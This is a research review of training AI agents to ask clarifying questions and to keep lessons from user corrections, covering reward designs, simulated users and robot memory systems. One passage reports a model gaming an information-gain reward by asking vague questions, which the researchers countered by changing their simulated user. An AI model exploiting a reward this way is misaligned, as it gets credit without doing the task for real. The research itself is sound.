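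Dai and colleagues tested whether models can work out which task a user wants when they are free to ask questions. A model playing the user starts with a vague request, such as "I need something to keep him busy", and gradually reveals more. After each turn, the assistant ranks 15 candidate tasks in a separate conversation, so that the list doesn't give it clues in the main one. When the 14 models tested committed to a task, they ranked the right one first 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in command-line tasks, compared with about 7% for guessing.

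Some models hardly asked any questions, and GPT-5.4 committed within about two turns on average. But asking more wasn't enough to do well. The small Qwen3.5-9B took six to nine turns and did worse than average in all three settings. The models ran with little or no reasoning, and newer ones may do better.

In a small test with five products and more specific requests, people found the right product in 48% of 50 sessions, compared with 36.9% for the best model and about 25% for the typical one. The difference between people and the best model is within the margin of error. When the researchers gave the models the conversations that people had held and asked them to guess the product from those, the typical model's score rose to 49.5%. So the models could identify the right product from good answers, but they didn't ask the questions needed to get those answers.

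### Learners that pay for questions

For about a decade, researchers have been training agents to ask questions. In *Learning Through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016), a simulated teacher asks a learner about films. Some of the teacher's questions contain misspelled words that the learner has never seen, and sometimes the learner's database lacks the facts it needs. The learner may ask one question before it answers. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, minus a penalty *c* if it asked a question. The researchers varied *c* between 0 and 2 to represent the teacher's patience.

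If asking raises the learner's chance of being right from *p* to *p*′, its expected reward rises by 2(*p*′ − *p*), so it should ask when the penalty for asking, *c*, is less than that. In separate experiments with no penalty, learners that asked the teacher to rephrase a misspelled question got 89% right, against 75% for learners that never asked. With that improvement, asking would be worthwhile for *c* up to about 0.27. When the answer was missing from the database, asking for it raised accuracy from under 1% to 88.5%, so asking would be worthwhile for *c* up to about 1.75.

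One model decided whether to ask and another gave the answer. The researchers first trained the answering model alone, then trained both with reinforcement learning. The learners behaved much as the formula predicts. Those facing misspelled questions always asked when the penalty for asking was low and asked less as it rose, while those that already understood the question did not ask. Learners trained to always ask did worse than the others when they had to answer without help, scoring 64% rather than 75% on misspelled questions.

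The IGLU contests of 2021 and 2022 returned to a block-building world similar to Minecraft. In the second contest, entrants had to predict whether an instruction needed a clarifying question and then rank possible questions. The contest scored entries against questions people had asked, so it rewarded asking what a person would ask, whether or not the answer would have improved the building.

### Rewarding what the answer reveals

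A language model can ask about almost anything, so it may learn very slowly from a reward for the final result alone. Several methods from 2026 address this by hiding from the model some information that the trainer knows, then rewarding the model for finding it.

M R and colleagues do this in the most direct way. They start with a very detailed description of a photograph and split it into separate details, such as the colour of a car. They then hide between 1 and 15 of these and have a model rewrite the rest as a natural request for an image. The assistant asks one question for each hidden detail. The simulated user can see the full description, but has instructions to answer only what the assistant asks. Finally, the assistant writes its own description of the image, and another model checks which hidden details are in it. The reward is

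details recovered / details hidden.

If the assistant recovers three out of four details, the reward is 0.75. During training, the assistant attempts each request 32 times, and each reward is compared with the group's average. Details that the assistant could have guessed from the request tend to appear in most attempts, so they hardly affect the comparison, and most of the credit goes to good questions.

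The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model. It recovered 27.7% of the hidden details before training and 78.2% after. When it wasn't allowed to ask anything, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% after, so training had improved its questions rather than its guesses.

This reward arrives at the end of the conversation, so it doesn't show which question helped. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, solve this credit assignment problem with a method called CIGAsk, which scores every question separately. It applies to questions with a known correct answer, for example about a financial table. The reward has three parts:

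1. At the end, the model receives a score between 0 and 1 for how much its answer overlaps with the correct one.
2. After each clarifying question, a frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change, estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the user's reply and once without it. The gain is log *P*(correct answer, given the reply) − log *P*(correct answer, without the reply). The method limits it to between −0.5 and 2, multiplies it by 0.3 and adds it to the reward.
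3. A label says whether the request was ambiguous. The model gets 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for not asking. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request, and gets nothing for leaving one alone.

Suppose a user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" and the table has figures for 2018 and 2019. If the model asks which year the user means, the reply might raise the probability of the right figure from 0.3 to 0.9. The log probability then rises by log 3, or about 1.1, which adds 0.33 to the reward. If the model asks "Could you provide more context?" and the user repeats the request, the probability stays at 0.3 and the question adds nothing to the reward.

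Both extra parts improved the results. On the main financial test, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.795 for its answers, compared with 0.744 without the second part, 0.736 without the third and 0.683 without either. The score fell to 0.607 when the model in training scored its own questions instead of a frozen model scoring them, perhaps because the standard shifted as the model changed.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, use a similar reward for customer-service agents, but base it on how much more likely the user's whole goal becomes after the reply. They found that if the simulated user reveals the goal in response to any question, the model can earn a high reward by asking vague ones. Their simulated user therefore gives details only in response to specific, relevant questions. The success rate rose by a modest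 3.7% on average across five agents, with 0.3 extra steps per task. The model being trained also does the scoring, so a frozen copy may not always be necessary.

### Comparing asking with carrying on

These rewards measure what a reply adds to the conversation. They don't measure what the same agent would have achieved by carrying on. It might have looked up the fact in a database, or asked about it later anyway. CLEAT estimates this difference by trying both:

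1. The training system pauses a conversation at a point where the agent could ask something. A fixed component lists possible topics, such as the travel date or the budget.
2. The system runs the rest of the conversation several times and lets the agent do as it likes, including asking its own questions.
3. It then goes back to the same point, with the same hidden goal, asks about one of the topics, adds the reply and lets the agent continue from there.
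4. The average result of the third step minus that of the second is the value of the question for this agent.
5. A small model called the controller learns to predict this value from the conversation alone. The agent learns from the results of all the runs, and the cycle starts again with the updated agent.

In the third step, the system usually tries one topic that the controller favours and another chosen independently of the controller, in case the controller has predicted too low a value for a useful topic. After training, the controller asks about the topic with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. Otherwise, the agent continues without asking.

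The cycle has to repeat because the value of asking changes as the agent learns. Suppose the agent books the right flight 40% of the time on its own and 70% of the time after asking about the budget, so the question adds 30 percentage points. If the agent later learns to find the budget in the company's travel policy, it may succeed 68% of the time on its own, and the same question adds almost nothing.

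CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings that Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested with the small model Qwen3-4B. The margin was large in travel planning (63.7% against 50.5% for the next best method) but under one point in two other settings. When the researchers stopped updating the controller partway, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points in the six settings they checked, which supports the idea that old estimates become outdated.

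Guiding the training towards informative questions instead of valuable ones helped in four of the six settings, but in airline and telecom customer service it was worse than no guidance. This may be because the number of turns was limited, so every informative but useless question left fewer turns for the task. The flight example suggests the same thing.

The method takes a lot of compute because it needs several complete runs from the same point. It also requires rewinding the conversation, which is impossible with a real user.

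### Questions that the user can answer

Software tasks make such comparisons even harder, because each attempt can involve 30 steps of reading and editing code. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) wanted to avoid running the whole task for every set of questions, so they worked out what makes a question useful and then rewarded that directly.

Researchers removed different kinds of information from descriptions of real software bugs and ran a coding agent on 700 of the results. The agent succeeded on 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% when it had the complete descriptions. Statistical analysis suggested that error messages and similar evidence of the failure mattered most, followed by details of how to fix it, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The researchers also compared questions that the complete description answered with questions that it didn't. Users can usually paste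 an error message or name a software version, but few can say in what order the program's internal components run.

The reward for their model, CLARITI, is the average of four scores between 0 and 1:

- the share of questions that the description doesn't already answer;
- the share that are neither repetitive nor generic;
- the share that the user could answer, judging by the complete description;
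- how much the requested kinds of information affected success in the earlier analysis.

Scoring follows this order, and a set of questions that does too badly on one score fails, whatever its later scores. The order matters because a model could otherwise do well on the third score by asking for things the user had already written.

| Who asked the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
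|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the complete description | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI, which has 8 billion parameters, did about as well as the far larger GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. The two differed by three successes out of 250 tasks. Even with CLARITI, only 37% of questions were answerable, or about one per task. That leaves a lot of room for improvement, although a real user might be able to answer more of them by knowing things that aren't in the bug report.

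When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the third score from the reward, the success rate fell to 24.4%, hardly better than asking nothing. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by filling the agent's context with useless text. This may be part of the cause, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%. GPT-5 nano had the same share and solved 29.6% of tasks, so something else about the questions must also have changed.

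### Asking too much and too little

Untrained models can be bad at choosing when to ask. When a prompt let it decide whether to ask, the model behind CIGAsk asked questions in response to 33% of ambiguous requests and 41% of clear ones. In Deng and colleagues' tests, an untrained model asked 4.2 questions per task, and the agent did slightly worse than with no questions. After training, the model asked 1.3 and the agent did better. The researchers also tried a reward based on another model's rating of each question. That led to 2.9 questions per task and a lower success rate than asking nothing, so questions that a model rates highly may not be useful.

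A trained agent can still ask too often. CIGAsk asked for clarification on 87.3% of ambiguous requests and 26.0% of clear ones, but only 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 requests, it would query about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and about 218 of the 840 clear ones, so around 61% of the requests it queried would be clear. Trained without the reward for asking at the right time, it would query only about 27 ambiguous and 30 clear requests. That reward made the model ask much more often without raising the proportion of questions that were needed. On two sets of general-knowledge questions outside its training, the model asked 6% to 9% of the time.

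The Beam technical report (November 2026) found that training on collaboration with users led to needless questions in other conversations, which the developers reduced with penalties. Such a penalty acts as the cost term in the value formula, and it can be too high or too low. When Li, Miller and colleagues raised the penalty for asking, the weaker learners asked fewer questions and got more answers wrong.

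M R and colleagues found the opposite problem. When they let their trained assistant decide when to stop, it usually asked fewer questions than there were hidden details, and it recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less of the missing information. It had probably never learned when to stop, because it always asked a set number of questions during training.

Penalizing each turn during training may help with both problems. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with a reward that rises as the right task ranks higher and falls slightly with every turn. On vague shopping requests, the model found the right product 23.6% of the time instead of 15.2%, in 7.9 turns instead of 8.9. Cases where it was confident but wrong fell from 53% to 19%.

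### From simulated users to people

Nearly all of these results come from simulated users, which don't get impatient, have a precisely defined goal and usually have access to the complete answer. CIGAsk, CLEAT, CLARITI and Deng and colleagues' method have no published tests with real people, so their results are weak evidence of how a person would react to the questions.

Where researchers have compared simulated users with people, the results are fairly encouraging. Dai and colleagues replaced their simulated shopper with people for three of the assistants. The assistants found the right product 40.9% of the time with people and 42.0% with the simulation, and the conversations were about equally long. But the participants described things they had already bought, so the comparison can't show whether the simulation behaves like a shopper with only a vague idea of what they want.

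M R and colleagues ran the most thorough test, a study with 76 people whose main design they registered in advance. Each participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image and answered up to 15 questions from the assistant, stopping whenever they liked. Everyone used both the original and the trained assistant, three times each. With the trained one, the final images were closer to the photograph, people answered an average of 2.81 questions instead of 4.90, and a round took 440 seconds instead of 534.

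The questions were longer, though, and so were the answers. Participants and the trained assistant exchanged an average of 267 words per round, compared with 195 for the original assistant. Most of these studies measure burden by counting questions, which doesn't capture the added length. The study didn't measure how much effort participants felt the conversations took.

The benefit was also much smaller with people than in simulation. With simulated users, training improved the similarity between the result and the original by 0.04 to 0.20, depending on the setting and on whether the comparison used text or images. With people, the improvement was 0.01 to 0.03. The two sets of numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a plausible reason for the gap is that the participants left less to ask about. Half of them began with a description of at least 74 words, while the simulated requests had important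 details deliberately removed.

Real people also stopped for different reasons than simulated users did. The researchers had trained another version of the assistant with an impatient simulated user that quit after a random number of questions, regardless of their quality. It did no better than the other version, even with impatient simulated users. Real participants stopped sooner when the questions were better, perhaps because they felt they had already conveyed what mattered. M R and colleagues suggest building simulated users whose patience depends on how much important information is still missing.

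## Teaching an agent a new word or rule that it keeps

The answer to a clarifying question usually applies only to the current task. If a player explains what a gargoyle is, the agent should remember the next day and recognise a gargoyle on a different tower. CraftAssist's memory could retain a tag, but the tag applied to a single object, so it didn't help the agent recognise others. Researchers have since tried storing lessons in a model's parameters, in a grammar of user-defined phrases, and in written notes that the agent looks up later.

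### Learning a language from clicks

*Learning Language Games through Interaction* (Wang, Liang and Manning, 2016) describes a computer that starts with no vocabulary. In the game, SHRDLURN, the player sees a row of stacks of coloured blocks and a target arrangement, and types commands in any language. The computer can add and remove blocks, and can select stacks by position or by the colour of the top block, but it has to learn which words refer to which actions. It ranks the possible actions and shows the player the result of each. The player scrolls down to the right result and picks it, which carries out the action and gives the computer a training example.

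Internally, each action is a logical form such as remove(with(red)), which takes the top block off every stack that has red on top. The computer gives logical form *z* for command *x* the probability

*p*(*z* | *x*) = exp(θ · φ(*x*, *z*)) / (the sum of the same expression over all candidate forms).

Here φ records which words or short phrases occur with which pieces of logical form, and θ holds a weight for each pair. All weights start at zero, so every action is equally likely at first.

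After a click, the computer changes the weights to make the chosen result more probable. Several logical forms may lead to the same result, for example if the only red-topped stack is also the leftmost one, so the computer adds up their probabilities. Leaving aside a small penalty on large weights, each weight changes by

step size × (average count of the pair among forms that give the chosen result − average count among all forms),

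with both averages weighted by the current probabilities.

Suppose there are only four actions (remove red, remove cyan, add red, add cyan) and the step size is 1. The player types "remove red" and picks the right result. The weights linking either word to removing or to red rise to 0.5, and those linking either word to adding or to cyan fall to −0.5. If the player repeats the command, the right action now scores 4 × 0.5 = 2, two others score 0, and "add cyan" scores −2. The probability of the right action has risen from 25% to about 78%.

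But the computer still links "remove" to red as strongly as to removing. If the player types "remove cyan" next, the top guess is removing red, at 53%. When the player picks the right result, this second example starts to separate the verb from the colour. The weight between "remove" and red falls to about −0.23, and the weight between "remove" and removing rises to about 0.77.

A person would probably have guessed better the second time. If "remove red" already means removing red, "remove cyan" presumably means something else. Psychologists have observed this habit, known as mutual exclusivity, in children learning words. Wang and colleagues imitated it by having the computer work out which command a cooperative player would choose for each action. In their illustration, the computer has seen one example and gives these probabilities:

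| Possible action | If the player types "remove red" | If the player types "remove cyan" | "remove cyan", after reasoning about the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing red | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Removing cyan | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| Anything else | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.38 |

A player who wanted to remove red would type "remove cyan" with probability 0.6 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 0.43. For each of the other two rows, the probability is 0.2 / (0.1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.67. Scaling these three numbers to add up to 1 gives the last column. Removing red is no longer the most likely action, but removing cyan is still no more likely than the remaining actions.

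### How the players' wording affected learning

A hundred crowd workers each taught a fresh copy of the system over 50 building tasks. Twenty-two of them never really taught it a language. They typed things like "how are you" and scrolled through the list to find the right result, which was 21.6 places down on average. The others scrolled 7.4 places on average, and the best of them scrolled about three.

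The most successful players used short, consistent commands. Many players adapted over time, for example by shortening "Remove the red ones" to "Remove red" or by no longer alternating between "remove" and "discard". English wasn't necessary, since one player used Polish and five invented their own languages. But a player who left out the spaces, as in "orangeonorangerightmost", had to scroll about 14 places, because the computer treated every command as a single new word. Players who used coordinates ("row two column two") or described the finished arrangement also did badly, probably because the computer's logical forms had nothing similar.

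For the ten best players, the computer's first guess was right 48.6% of the time, or 52.8% when it also reasoned about the player. A version that memorised whole commands was right 25.4% of the time. Across all 100 players, reasoning about the player raised accuracy only from 33.3% to 33.8%, and it could make guesses worse when a player's wording was inconsistent. The researchers ranked players by how little they scrolled, which is almost the same as ranking them by the computer's accuracy, so the comparisons between methods are more informative than the top group's high scores.

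### Definitions that a community shares

Clicking can teach the computer only if the right result is on the list. In SHRDLURN, it was always among the first 125. But a small box of 3 × 3 × 4 cells with ten colours has 10³⁶ possible arrangements, too many to scroll through. *Naturalizing a Programming Language via Interactive Learning* (Wang, Ginn and colleagues, 2017) therefore let players explain what they meant in words. Its system, Voxelurn, is a three-dimensional building world that many people teach at once.

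Voxelurn starts with an exact core language of fewer than 100 grammar rules. Players who type a phrase it doesn't understand can define it using phrases it does. One definition of "add palm tree" is to make a brown trunk, go to the top of the tree and add leaves. Each step has its own definition, which eventually leads back to the core language. Players can't redefine the core, because when the researchers allowed this, "red" could come to mean many different colours, and the ambiguity spread uncontrollably.

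Suppose a player defines "add red top times 3" as "repeat 3 [add red top]". The system looks for parts that have the same meaning in both phrases, which here are "red", "top" and "3". It replaces them with their categories to get a general rule:

add *C* *D* times *N* → repeat *N* [add *C* *D*],

where *C* is any colour, *D* any direction and *N* any number. Voxelurn now understands "add blue left times 7" as well. It can also replace the whole of "add red top" with the category of actions, *A*, which gives the broader rule "*A* times *N* → repeat *N* [*A*]".

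Replacing larger parts is riskier. Suppose "add red left and here" means "add red left; add red". Replacing "add red left" with *A* would give the rule "*A* and here → *A*; add red". A player who then typed "add blue left and here" would get a blue block on the left and a red one here. The correct rule replaces only the colour and the direction. Voxelurn creates one rule that replaces only such simple values, and another that uses the replacements its parser currently scores highest. It also keeps learning from clicks, much as SHRDLURN does, so rules that often generalise badly should rank lower over time.

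Seventy workers qualified by copying a fixed structure, and 42 of them then built whatever they liked. Over three days they made 230 structures and wrote 2,495 definitions, which the system turned into 2,817 grammar rules. Commands that used language they had taught it made up 72.9% of all accepted commands and 85.9% of the last 10,000.

That last figure measures what people chose to use, not how often Voxelurn understood them. Players accepted a result for only 57% of the 64,075 commands they tried. Many definitions were just abbreviations, such as "l" for "select left", and the researchers paid bonuses to workers whose definitions others used. But players also taught larger concepts, such as "add green monster", and the programs became longer relative to the commands that produced them. Players can add to Voxelurn's grammar themselves, which avoids one limit of CraftAssist's fixed grammar.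 But every definition still has to reduce to core commands, so nobody could teach it chess this way either.

### Keeping a lesson as a note

A language model already understands most everyday phrases, so it can keep a lesson as an ordinary sentence. Researchers can train models to make better use of feedback within a conversation, but the agent still needs somewhere to store the lesson for later ones. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, gave an agent a separate set of notes for each user. It works in a three-step loop:

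1. Before acting, the agent searches its notes for relevant preferences. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't help, it asks the user a question and stores the answer.
2. It chooses an action based on the request, the notes it found and any answer it received.
3. If the user says the action was wrong, it updates the notes.

A note is a short sentence, such as "Kate's favorite snack is energy bar." The system stores each note with an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and retrieves the notes whose embeddings are closest to that of the current situation. When the user gives feedback, a language model first checks whether it contains personal information, so that "thank you" doesn't become a note. The model then condenses the feedback into a sentence. If an existing note is similar enough, the model rewrites that note to include the new information.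 Otherwise, the system adds a new note. The weights of the language model (GPT-4o in the main tests) never change.

The researchers tested the agent with simulated users in two settings. In the household setting, 40 users with deliberately unusual tastes asked for things like "my favorite drink", and the right choice often depended on the user's state, such as being drowsy or cold. In the shopping setting, 20 users wanted products such as cameras, and a single unacceptable feature made a product the wrong choice. The agent could ask at most one question per task. It first learned each user's preferences and then took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences without telling the agent, let it learn again, and retested it.

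| Success in tests | Household, original preferences | Household, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Notes from questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Notes from corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Notes from both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

Corrections provided most of the benefit. Adding questions improved the test scores by at most 3.4 points. In the household setting after the change, the gain was only 0.5 points, within the margin of error. Questions helped more during learning, when they saved users from many early mistakes.

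In the household setting, an agent that learned only by asking questions ended up doing worse than one without notes. Once its notes contained an answer, it saw no ambiguity and stopped asking, even though the answer was out of date. The agents in AM-Bench rarely asked about unstated rules, probably for a similar reason. The agent without notes did better after the household preferences changed, which suggests that the new preferences were easier to guess. In shopping, all the agents with notes improved, perhaps because they had a second chance to learn about features they had missed.

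Liang and colleagues also prove that corrections are necessary in a simple version of the problem. Suppose an agent carries out *T* tasks with two options each, and the user's preference switches once, at a random time. An agent that never uses corrections can't tell when the switch happened and makes at least about *T*/4 mistakes on average, or 250 in 1,000 tasks. An agent that uses them makes one mistake and then adapts. The proof assumes that after one correction, the agent gets every task right until the next change. In its best results, the agent with both kinds of feedback still failed about 30% of the tasks, so real lessons evidently don't carry over that well.

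Rewriting notes can also introduce errors or lose information. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) cites evidence that errors build up when a language model repeatedly rewrites its own memory. The paper tests a simulated robot that has to find objects in a home whose routines change, for example because somebody is sick. Keeping the record of past sightings available helped the robot search. If an agent keeps only the note "Avery's favorite is now coffee", it loses the earlier preference for herbal tea, which may come back.

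### Corrections that a robot can reuse

Robots need to retain lessons about movements and plans as well as users' tastes. *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes DROC, an early system that does this, built around GPT-4. Asked to put scissors in a closed drawer, the robot might reach for the scissors first. When the user says, "You should open the drawer first", the language model classifies the correction as being about the plan rather than a particular movement. It then replans and extracts a general lesson, such as that the robot can hold only one thing at a time. It also saves details from corrections to movements, such as where to grip a handle and how far to pull.

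For a new task, DROC looks for lessons from tasks with a similar meaning, then compares images of the objects, because two drawers can fit the same description even though one has a handle and the other a knob. The researchers tested lessons about plans on seven pairs of tasks, with only three trials per pair. In each pair, a lesson from the first task also applied to the second. Depending on the kind of lesson, the second task needed an average of 0 to 0.67 corrections, compared with 1 to 1.5 when the system saved whole plans instead of extracting lessons.

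Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, went further by having a language model write the robot's program and turn corrections into reusable skills. A user told their system, ARCHITECT, to keep lowering a pasta box until it touched the shelf, and not to let go too high. The model wrote a skill named "Guarded Place on Surface", with instructions, sample code and warnings. With this skill, the robot lowers the object by up to 25 centimetres, stops when it detects a force of about 5 newtons, and only then opens the gripper. The user hadn't mentioned forces, but the model turned the request into something the robot could measure. It also extended the skill to tables and trays.

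Six people taught the robot to place a cup on a table, then had it place a pasta box on a shelf. Without further corrections, the robot succeeded at the second task for four of the six people when it had the skills from the first task, and for none when it didn't. When people could correct the robot, having those skills reduced the average number of corrections in the second task from 4.67 to 0.83.

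Both failures with skills involved people who had given only one correction during the first task. If the robot happened to grasp the cup well, there was nothing to correct, so it had learned nothing it could use when a later grasp went wrong. This could be a serious problem for long-tailed tasks, where many mistakes won't come up until it is too late to prepare for them.

ARCHITECT also succeeded more often with corrections from an expert than with corrections from a vision-language model. In a separate test of eight tasks, with up to five corrections each, its average success rate was 81% with the expert's corrections and 38% with the model's. People noticed things that the cameras didn't show well, such as the gripper releasing an object slightly too high.

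### How far a lesson should reach

*CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that puts a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table. The user says, "Not there," and may want drinks kept away from either the laptop or the edge. If someone then moves the laptop to the middle of the table, the original spot is fine under the first rule but wrong under the second. The paper uses the term "reach" for the situations in which a correction should apply.

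CRAFT's rule learner assigns a probability to each of about 1,800 possible rules. After every verdict, it multiplies a rule's probability by 0.95 if the rule agrees with the verdict and by 0.05 if it doesn't, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose only the laptop rule and the edge rule are left, at 50% each. "Not there" fits both, so they stay at 50%. Later, the laptop is in the middle, the robot puts a glass in the original spot and the user accepts it. The probability of the laptop rule is now

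(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 95%.

The robot could also have asked about the laptop when it first heard "Not there", since the answer could change where the next glass goes.

An agent can also remember individual cases and reuse the verdict from the most similar ones. Zhang and colleagues compared the approaches at 150 simulated sites, where an acceptable action scored 1, an unacceptable one −1, and doing nothing 0. A simple statistical model helped the rule learner with requirements that its rules couldn't express. The combined method relied on memory when a situation was nearly identical to an earlier one. Otherwise it mixed the predictions of the rule learner and the memory, giving more weight to the one that had been more accurate so far.

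| Average score per job | Every situation new | About 62% of jobs repeat a situation |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of similar cases | 0.492 | 0.653 |
| Rules | 0.551 | 0.621 |
| Combined | 0.573 | 0.699 |

Rules did better than memory in new situations but worse in repeated ones. An agent with many rare tasks depends more on how it handles new situations (the first column), where combining rules with memory was only slightly better than using rules alone.

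In two small robot simulations, the combined method did worse than language-model agents with editable notes when a requirement changed without warning. It completed 21 and 17 of 30 jobs correctly after such changes, while the language-model agents completed 23 and 22. Over all the jobs, the combined method did slightly better, partly because the language-model agents sometimes ran out of time. Old verdicts and high-confidence rules can both persist after the requirement they came from has changed. All of these tests used simulated feedback.

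Liang and colleagues give an example of an agent applying a lesson too broadly. Kate tells the agent that Coke is her favourite drink. The next day, when she is sleepy, the agent brings her Coke, and she explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. The original note was true, but it didn't include the circumstances in which it applied. People rarely state these when they answer a question, and they may not think of them until the agent makes a mistake.

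An agent can also fail to use a relevant lesson that it has stored and retrieved at the right time. In *A Pragmatist Robot* (2025), a robot had to put a tennis ball in a box, but a mug was in the way. The robot retrieved a lesson about clearing an obstruction. However, its vision-language model assessed the mug as barely in the way and did not apply the lesson, and the robot failed.

When an agent applies a lesson too broadly, it does something wrong and the user can object. Applying a lesson too narrowly is often harder to notice, because the agent may do nothing and the user may just do the job without complaining. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) describes a robot that stores rules pairing a trigger with an action. If the person performs an action that a rule had assigned to the robot, the system treats this as a sign that the trigger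 was probably too strict. This seems sensible, though sometimes people simply want to do things themselves.

### Where to keep the lesson

| | Definitions | Stored text | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate, but the teacher has to spell out the meaning | Immediate | Immediate in a small parser, often hours in a large model |
| Reach | The cases that fit the new grammar rule | Depends on finding the note and interpreting it well | Anything with similar features, including unrelated cases |
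| Inspection and removal | Readable, but other definitions may depend on it | Readable and usually easy to edit or delete | No separate entry to read or delete |
| Conflicting teachers | Can rank rules by who wrote them and who is asking | Can keep separate notes for each person | Tend to blend unless the model knows who is speaking |

SHRDLURN's parser has simple weights and can learn from a click during the game. Updating a large model is much slower, and is a lot of work for a lesson that fits in one sentence. Chen, Jain and colleagues note that adapting a robot model with 7 billion parameters takes hours on specialised hardware, even with only about a thousand demonstrations.

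Separate entries also make mistakes easier to trace. *Teach and Grow* (2026), which proposes storing a robot's skills as named behaviours, argues that this makes it clear which behaviour to fix after a failure and keeps earlier skills available. When Sun and colleagues retrained CraftAssist's parser, it did worse on its old test, and they could not have undone this by deleting a single entry. But deleting a readable entry can also damage things that were correct. Deleting Voxelurn's definition of "add leaves here" would presumably break every tree that uses it, and a note that a model has rewritten several times may mix a false statement with true ones.

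After a weight update, the agent can use the lesson without retrieving it, whereas it has to look up a note. ARCHITECT also avoids retrieval by loading every skill before each task, which works for a small library but would take a lot of compute with thousands of skills.

When teachers disagree, it helps to know who taught what. Voxelurn learned, for each pair of players, whether one tended to accept the other's definitions, and some pairs were much more compatible than others. One worker had defined many concepts as single short words, and the system learned to give that worker's rules the least weight. Liang and colleagues avoid disagreements by keeping each user's notes separate, which works well for personal preferences. But if a hundred users need the agent to know the same fact about a product, each of them has to teach it.

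Even a single teacher can be inconsistent. Liang and colleagues' agent cannot distinguish a change of mind from a mistake, so one wrong correction can overwrite a correct note.

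## Learning by predicting what the teacher will say

CraftAssist's parser could learn from a mistake only after workers had built the right logical form, and SHRDLURN needed a user to click on the right result. But people already comment on answers in ordinary conversation, and their comments often include the right answer. *Dialog-based Language Learning* (Weston, 2016) proposed forward prediction, which trains a model to predict how the other speaker will respond to its answer. The model can then learn from these comments without anyone turning them into labels or scores.

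### Why the prediction requires knowing the answer

Suppose a teacher tells a story in which Mary goes to the hallway, John moves to the bathroom, and Mary travels to the kitchen. The teacher asks where Mary is, the learner says "bedroom", and the teacher replies, "No, the answer is kitchen." In forward prediction, the model receives the story, the question and the answer "bedroom", and has to pick the teacher's reply from a list. It can't reliably predict the word "kitchen" unless it works out from the story that Mary is there. If the learner had said "kitchen", the model would need the same knowledge to predict a "yes".

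Weston used a memory network, a small neural network that looks up relevant sentences before it answers. It represents each sentence as a vector (a list of numbers), compares the question with every sentence in the story, and adds the best-matching sentences to the question's vector. It does this twice, then uses the resulting vector *u* to give each candidate answer *i* a probability *p*ᵢ. Normally, the network would then give the most probable answer and stop.

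For forward prediction, Weston added one more step, which combines the candidate answers into a new vector:

*o* = the sum over all candidates *i* of *p*ᵢ × (*y*ᵢ + β × [*i* = *a*]).

Here *y*ᵢ is the vector for candidate *i*, and *a* is the answer the learner gave. The bracket equals 1 for that answer and 0 for the others. The network learns the vector β, which marks the learner's answer. It then combines *o* with *u* and chooses the reply that best matches the result.

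Suppose the network gives "kitchen" a probability of 0.9 and "bedroom" and "hallway" 0.05 each. If the learner said "bedroom", *o* consists mostly of the vector for "kitchen" and contains only 0.05 of the marker. The small amount of marker suggests that the teacher will say "no", and the rest of the vector suggests "kitchen" as the correction. If the learner said "kitchen", *o* contains 0.9 of the marker, which suggests a "yes". But if the network can't tell where Mary is and gives each place a probability of one third, the amount of marker is the same whatever the learner said, so the network can't use it to predict the reply.

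Training therefore improves the predictions partly by moving *p* towards the true answer. The network learns where Mary is because this helps it predict the reply, without being trained to earn praise or having to learn that "yes" is better than "no". Removing the extra step after training leaves an ordinary question-answering network.

### Ten kinds of feedback

Weston tested the idea on two datasets. One, bAbI, has stories like the one about Mary, with 1,000 training questions. The other has about 96,000 training questions about films. The learner's answers came from one of three fixed policies, which were right 50%, 10% or 1% of the time. Weston compared forward prediction with imitating only the answers that received a reward, and with a combination that trained one network on both. The table shows the percentage of new bAbI questions each method answered correctly, for the three policies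 in that order.

| What the learner sees | Imitating rewarded answers | Forward prediction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert's answers, without comments | 100 / 100 / 100 | 23 / 30 / 29 | 99 / 99 / 100 |
| "Yes" or "no", and a reward if right | 99 / 92 / 91 | 93 / 54 / 30 | 99 / 92 / 96 |
| As above, plus the answer after a mistake | 99 / 96 / 92 | 99 / 96 / 99 | 99 / 100 / 98 |
| A hint after a mistake, such as "they are downstairs" | 99 / 91 / 90 | 97 / 99 / 66 | 99 / 100 / 100 |
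| A relevant fact after a mistake | 100 / 96 / 83 | 98 / 99 / 100 | 100 / 99 / 100 |
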